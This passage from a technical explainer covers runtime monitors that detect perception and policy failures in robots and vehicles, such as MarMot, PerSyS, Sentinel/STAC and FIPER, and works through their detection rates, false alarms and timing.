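2. Run the copy. The monitor mirrors the frame and runs the detector again. This second output never reaches the motors.
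3. Score. The mirrored copy produced a "person" box. Flipped back, it matches no box in the original, so the disagreement score is 1.
4. Compare. The score exceeds the threshold of 0.5, and the monitor marks the frame as suspect.
5. Wait. A persistence rule raises the alarm only after three suspect frames in a row.
6. Fall back. The robot slows down, stops, looks from another position or asks a person.

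The two runs take 80 milliseconds, short enough to finish before the next frame. Processing Church and Nikolian's four rotated views took about half a second on an embedded computer, so a monitor that slow could check only one frame in five.

Robots need the persistence rule because even a small false alarm rate per frame produces many alarms. At 10 frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames. If 1% of them trigger false alarms, the robot gets 360 an hour, or one every ten seconds. Getting only one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003% per frame. With 1,000 calibration frames, the lowest rate the counting rule for thresholds can guarantee is 1 in 1,001, or about 36 false alarms an hour.

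Successive frames look nearly the same, so false alarms can come in runs, and requiring three suspect frames in a row may not remove them. If a shiny patch of floor causes 20 suspect frames in a row each time, the 360 false alarms an hour form 18 runs, and the rule still raises an alarm in all 18. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the rule would reduce them to about one every 28 hours. The rule also delays every real alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which this robot moves 20 centimetres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves almost 3 metres.

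The right fallback depends on the cause of the error. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog on the road in front of a segmentation model that has no class for dogs. The model cannot label the dog correctly, so they advise against any recovery that depends on getting a better prediction. Stopping for every obstacle would make the car hardly usable. The car must stop for a pedestrian but need only slow a little for a moving vehicle, and a laser can detect an obstacle ahead but cannot distinguish between the two.

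### MarMot: metamorphic relations on a moving vehicle

MarMot, the monitor by Ayerdi and colleagues, applies this loop to networks that steer a vehicle along a lane. It runs the steering network on one altered copy of each frame, which may be darkened, recoloured, given random noise, slightly blurred or mirrored. The first four changes should leave the steering angle almost unchanged, and mirroring should reverse its sign. If the network steers 0.30 to the right on the original and 0.10 to the left on the mirrored copy, the disagreement score is 0.20.

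The mirror relation requires a camera in the middle of the vehicle and a task without a preferred side. It would be invalid for overtaking, which traffic rules usually allow on one side only. A network with a memory of earlier frames needs a separate memory for the altered frames so that the monitor doesn't affect the driving.

MarMot smooths the score by adding up the last ten values with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. The weights sum to about 2.9, so a disagreement that lasts only one frame must be 2.9 times as large as a steady one to reach the same total. The threshold is 10% above the highest total in seven laps of normal driving.

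The researchers tested this on the LeoRover, a small four-wheeled robot, which followed a track marked with coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres per second. They made it leave the track in three ways: applying filters such as fog or blur to the camera images, changing the surroundings (covering lines or placing obstacles), and replacing the network with faulty versions. The faulty networks had been trained with an unsuitable learning rate, noisy images or random steering angles as some of the labels.

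The table gives the percentage of failed runs in which each monitor raised an alarm, first for one circuit and then for a second.

| Monitor | Filtered images | Changed surroundings | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 35, 65 | 44, 56 | 100, 100 |
| Lower brightness | 15, 33 | 33, 33 | 83, 83 |
| Ten separately trained networks | 31, 37 | 11, 11 | 53, 33 |
| Best autoencoder | 17, 27 | 18, 11 | 12, 9 |
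| Monte Carlo dropout | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 33 |

The autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce the training images, and the monitor treats a poor reproduction as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. The monitor missed most of the faulty steering networks because it never runs the steering network. The mirror test runs that network and caught all 60 runs with faulty networks. The result for changed surroundings is less certain because it comes from only nine runs per circuit.

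The same test did worse on a simulated car with a different steering network, DAVE-2. The mirror image caught 43% of the failures from faulty networks, compared with 88% for the colour change and 79% for the best autoencoder. In simulated rain, fog, snow and darkness, the mirror image caught 54% and the autoencoder 100%. The best relation for one vehicle may therefore not be the best for another.

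False alarms were also a problem. On the second circuit, the mirror test raised them on three of 35 laps of normal driving. Those laps contain 8,320 frames, or about 14 minutes of driving, so the rate was roughly 13 false alarms an hour. On the first circuit, the test raised none in about 18 minutes, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of up to about 10 an hour.

The test also raised alarms when conditions were poor but the robot stayed on the track. On the first circuit, this happened in 50% of laps with mildly filtered images and 53% of laps with mildly faulty networks. Some of these alarms may be useful warnings, but a robot that stopped each time would have abandoned many laps it could have finished. For faulty networks, the size of the score still separated failed runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of 1.00 on both circuits. For filtered images, the AUROC was 0.86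 on one circuit and 0.40, which is worse than guessing, on the other.

The relations ran fast enough for 10 frames a second on the robot's own computer, except for random noise, which took 0.169 seconds per image, apparently because of an inefficient implementation. The time left after the alarm mattered more than computing speed. Runs with faulty networks lasted an average of 40 seconds on the first circuit and 20 on the second, and detection hardly changed when the researchers required the alarm to come four seconds before the robot left the track. With filtered images, the robot left the track within about 7 seconds on the first circuit and 5 on the second, and requiring the alarm just one or two seconds earlier made every monitor much worse.

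Ayerdi and colleagues scored all the monitors on recordings and used the moving robot only to measure the computing resources the monitors needed. The tests therefore don't show whether stopping or slowing down after an alarm would have kept the robot on the track.

### A second camera and the next frame

A robot can also use different real views of a scene as the transformation. A second camera captures the scene from a known distance to the side, and the next frame shows it after a short, measurable movement. These views require no image processing to create, and they contain information that a rotated copy lacks.

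*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes how Ramanagopal and colleagues used both kinds of view to find objects that a detector had missed. Missed objects are an especially difficult kind of confident error to detect because a missed pedestrian, for example, has no box and therefore no score, while a wrong box may at least have a low score.

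The stereo check moves each box from one camera's image to the other. With a focal length of 800 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, a person 12 metres away appears 20 pixels further left in the right-hand image. If the detector draws a box in the left-hand image but none at the shifted position in the right-hand image, it has either missed a person in the right-hand image or falsely detected one in the left. Someone hidden from one camera would cause a false alarm.

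The temporal check uses a tracker, which links boxes in successive frames into a path for each object. If the path breaks off while the object should still be in view, the detector has probably missed it. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a standing person 1.7 metres tall. Between two frames, the distance falls from 20 to 19 metres and the person's height in the image grows from 68 to about 72 pixels. The monitor can therefore predict the position and size of the next box. If the detector never finds the person, however, no path starts and the check cannot detect the error.

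Motion can also reveal a depth error that every rotated copy repeats. Suppose that a network reports 80% of the true depth. An object 5 metres away appears to be at 4.0 metres, and still does when the image rotates. Now the robot drives 1 metre closer and the network reports 3.2 metres. Adding the metre back gives 4.2, which disagrees with the first answer by 0.2. In general, for a true depth *Z*, a movement *m* and a network that reports *a* times the true depth, the difference is

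*a*(*Z* − *m*) + *m* − *aZ* = *m*(1 − *a*)

A longer movement therefore makes the error easier to detect, provided the robot measures its own motion accurately. A network whose estimates are always exactly 1 metre too short would still pass the check, because it would output 4.0 and then 3.0.

For a stationary object, the known camera motion also determines how the pose must change. If the motion turns camera coordinates by *R*m and shifts them by *t*m, the correct pose goes from (*R*, *t*) to (*R*m*R*, *R*m*t* + *t*m). The monitor can apply this change to the first prediction and compare the result with the second. The half-turned Cygnus prediction would still pass this check unless the new view showed a logo clearly enough to change the network's answer.

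Views that are nearly alike can share a mistake, as they did with the posters and the clustered video frames. But larger gaps between frames give people and vehicles more time to move. A person walking at 2 metres per second moves 20 centimetres between consecutive frames at 10 frames a second, and 2 metres between frames a second apart. The monitor has to tolerate that much change, so it will miss any smaller error.

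### Comparing sensors and modules

A different kind of sensor can expose mistakes that cameras share. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which bounce off a poster of a corridor even if a depth network mistakes the picture for a real corridor. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that uses lidar points to find the edges of the road near the car, then compares that area with the road marked by the camera's segmentation model. This check requires no transformed copies or human labels, but lidar also makes mistakes, for instance at mirrors.

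When a robot has several sensors, a monitor may also be able to work out which one is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) borrows a method for this from research on computers with many processors. Its monitor, PerSyS, treats each module (a sensor or program) as a point in a graph and each consistency test as an arrow from the testing module to the one being tested.

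Suppose the lidar's and radar's lists of obstacles agree, but the camera's list conflicts with both. If at most one of the three sensors is faulty, it must be the camera. If two may be faulty, the same results could also mean that the lidar and radar are both wrong.

A graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as no more than κ modules are faulty. The method assumes that a working module tests others correctly, but a faulty one may give any result at all. For a graph with *n* modules, three conditions are together necessary and sufficient:

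- κ is at most (*n* − 1)/2.
- At least κ other modules test each module.
- For every whole number *p* from 0 to κ − 1, any group of *n* − 2κ + *p* modules tests more than *p* modules outside the group.

The first condition allows no faults when there are only two modules, so comparing an image with a single transformed copy cannot show which prediction is wrong. With four quarter turns, it allows at most one fault, so the guarantee does not cover a mistake that the network repeats at all four angles. Adding sensors helps because they are less likely to fail together, but the number of modules alone does not reflect this.

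PerSyS also compares outputs over time. In its object-detection test, the graph contained the camera, lidar, radar and the program that merges their results. It could identify one fault using outputs from a single moment, and two using outputs from two successive moments. But a fault is counted separately at each moment, so a camera that fails at both moments reaches the limit of two.

Antonante and colleagues ran PerSyS with Apollo Auto, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. They placed an overturned truck in the car's lane, as in a 2020 crash in Taiwan, and varied the weather, light and traffic. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of the runs that contained it, which led to 14 collisions.

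PerSyS rated a conflict as high severity if the object was in the car's own lane and low severity if it was elsewhere on the road. The table shows the results for each setting.

| Setting | Critical alarms, correct | Critical alarms, false | False low-severity alarms | Time from failure to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 100% | 0% | 43% | 4.2 s |
| Night | 99.4% | 0.6% | 4.4% | 3.7 s |
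| Rain | 91.5% | 8.5% | 50% | 4.0 s |
| Traffic | 95.0% | 5.0% | 68% | 4.1 s |

Antonante and colleagues conclude that PerSyS would have prevented nearly all the accidents. However, the correct and false critical percentages add up to 100 in every row, so they appear to measure the share of critical alarms that were justified, not the share of collisions the monitor would have prevented. The false critical alarms in rain came from patches of wet road that Apollo had detected as obstacles. The severity levels make the system practical, since most of the unnecessary alarms concerned objects outside the car's lane and would not have made the car stop.

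The second experiment produced two faults, one more than the graph's limit for identification. The researchers corrupted the GPS signal for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, which also corrupted the position estimate that Apollo computed from it. PerSyS detected every failure, but it identified the right pair of faults in 46% of cases when it compared two successive moments and in none when it used a single moment. Detection may be enough for an emergency stop, but to keep a robot running on its remaining sensors, the system has to identify which ones are reliable.

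The diagnosis took less than 5 milliseconds for graphs of up to 25 modules, because the monitor compares outputs that the car has already computed. The monitor needs sensors with overlapping views. A small spacecraft with one camera has no second sensor to compare against, so it may only be able to use transformed copies and successive frames.

### When the robot's plan changes its mind

Many newer robots run a program, called a policy, that has learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images directly into movements. A policy has no separate list of objects or poses to check. It usually predicts a short sequence of actions, the robot carries out the first few, and the policy predicts again. A monitor can compare the two sequences where they overlap. The next camera frame is the new input, and the back-transformation is a shift in time.

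Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel on this idea. Its consistency test, STAC, has to account for these policies choosing their actions partly at random. For example, a robot may pass an obstacle on either the left or the right. STAC therefore samples many action sequences at each step and compares the whole set with the one from the previous step. The distance between the sets is about zero if half the sequences go left and half go right both times, but large if nearly all go left at one step and nearly all go right at the next.

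STAC adds up these distances over the task. It sets the alarm threshold using the totals from successful attempts, so that about 5% of them would exceed it. The simulated tasks had 50 such attempts, and the test on a real robot had 10. With 10, even using the highest total as the threshold can only limit false alarms to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

On a simulated task in which two robots closed a box, STAC distinguished failures from successes with 96% accuracy. Its advantage was clearest when the box was an unfamiliar size. In those tests, three detectors that measured only how unusual the images looked raised false alarms on every successful attempt. STAC did so on 7%, because the policy could often handle the new box and its plans stayed consistent.

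STAC was much weaker when the policy failed in a steady way, catching only 44% of failures such as standing still or confidently putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress, given a video of the task so far, a description of the goal and the time limit. Together, the two caught 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. The model took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to hit something.

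The model provides information about what the robot is supposed to achieve, which consistency tests lack. For example, the results from a rotated image, a second camera and a second action sequence can all agree even when the robot puts the cup on the wrong shelf.

Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, with ten successful attempts and ten failures. STAC caught eight failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and the two together caught all ten, with one false alarm. With only ten failures, catching all of them is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 70%.

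### STAC against newer detectors

Later comparisons were less favourable to STAC. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested it without the vision-language model on four simulated tasks, under normal and altered conditions, using two measures of accuracy. STAC was the most accurate in 4 of the 16 comparisons. The best new detector, which learns what camera images and robot positions look like in successful attempts, was the most accurate in 9 or 10, as the paper gives two different counts.

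STAC was also slow, usually raising the alarm after a successful attempt would have finished. Its fixed threshold is a likely reason. Suppose a successful attempt has 50 steps with a distance of 0.1 each, for a total of 5, and the threshold is 6. A failing attempt with twice the normal distance at every step needs 30 steps to reach the threshold. Xu and colleagues let the threshold for their own detectors change during the task, so the detectors can flag an early deviation immediately.

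Computing time was another obstacle for STAC. Drawing 256 action sequences took 1.45 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card, while the new detector took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds. Xu and colleagues therefore left STAC out of their tests on a real two-armed robot. Agia and colleagues had called its computing overhead negligible and did run it on a real robot, so the delay evidently depends on the policy, the hardware and the number of samples.

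The replacement is not clearly reliable either. On the real robot, which folded towels and wiped up spills, the best detectors averaged about 74% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When thresholds were set under normal conditions, most detectors flagged nearly every attempt under changed conditions, including successful ones. Agia and colleagues had found the same weakness in detectors that look only for unusual images. Fixing it required successful attempts from each new setting.

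In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) identified a different problem with STAC. A policy may be evenly split between left and right at one moment and settle on left at the next. The two sets of action sequences then differ greatly, even though the robot has only made a sensible choice. Their monitor, FIPER, instead measures how scattered the possible actions are around each distinct option. It raises an alarm only if, over a short period, the actions have been uncertain and the observations unusual.

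Requiring two signals has the opposite effect from Sentinel's rule, which requires only one. Suppose two independent detectors each catch 80% of failures and raise false alarms on 5% of successes.

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector | 96% | 9.8% |
| Both detectors | 64% | 0.25% |

Römer and colleagues report that, across five simulated and real environments, FIPER was more accurate and faster than the methods they compared it with. Its rule should still miss a policy's high-confidence errors, however unfamiliar the scene, because the uncertainty signal stays low. Sentinel includes a vision-language model to catch this kind of failure.

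Another approach compares several networks instead of several outputs from one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) studied large policies that turn random numbers into actions in small steps. They trained a small group of these policies and measured how far their steps differ at the same point. They report that this detected failures with accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods, in experiments that included real robots. Comparing separately trained networks can expose a mistake that one network would repeat on every copy of an image. But the networks learn from the same demonstrations, so an error in those demonstrations may well appear in every network.
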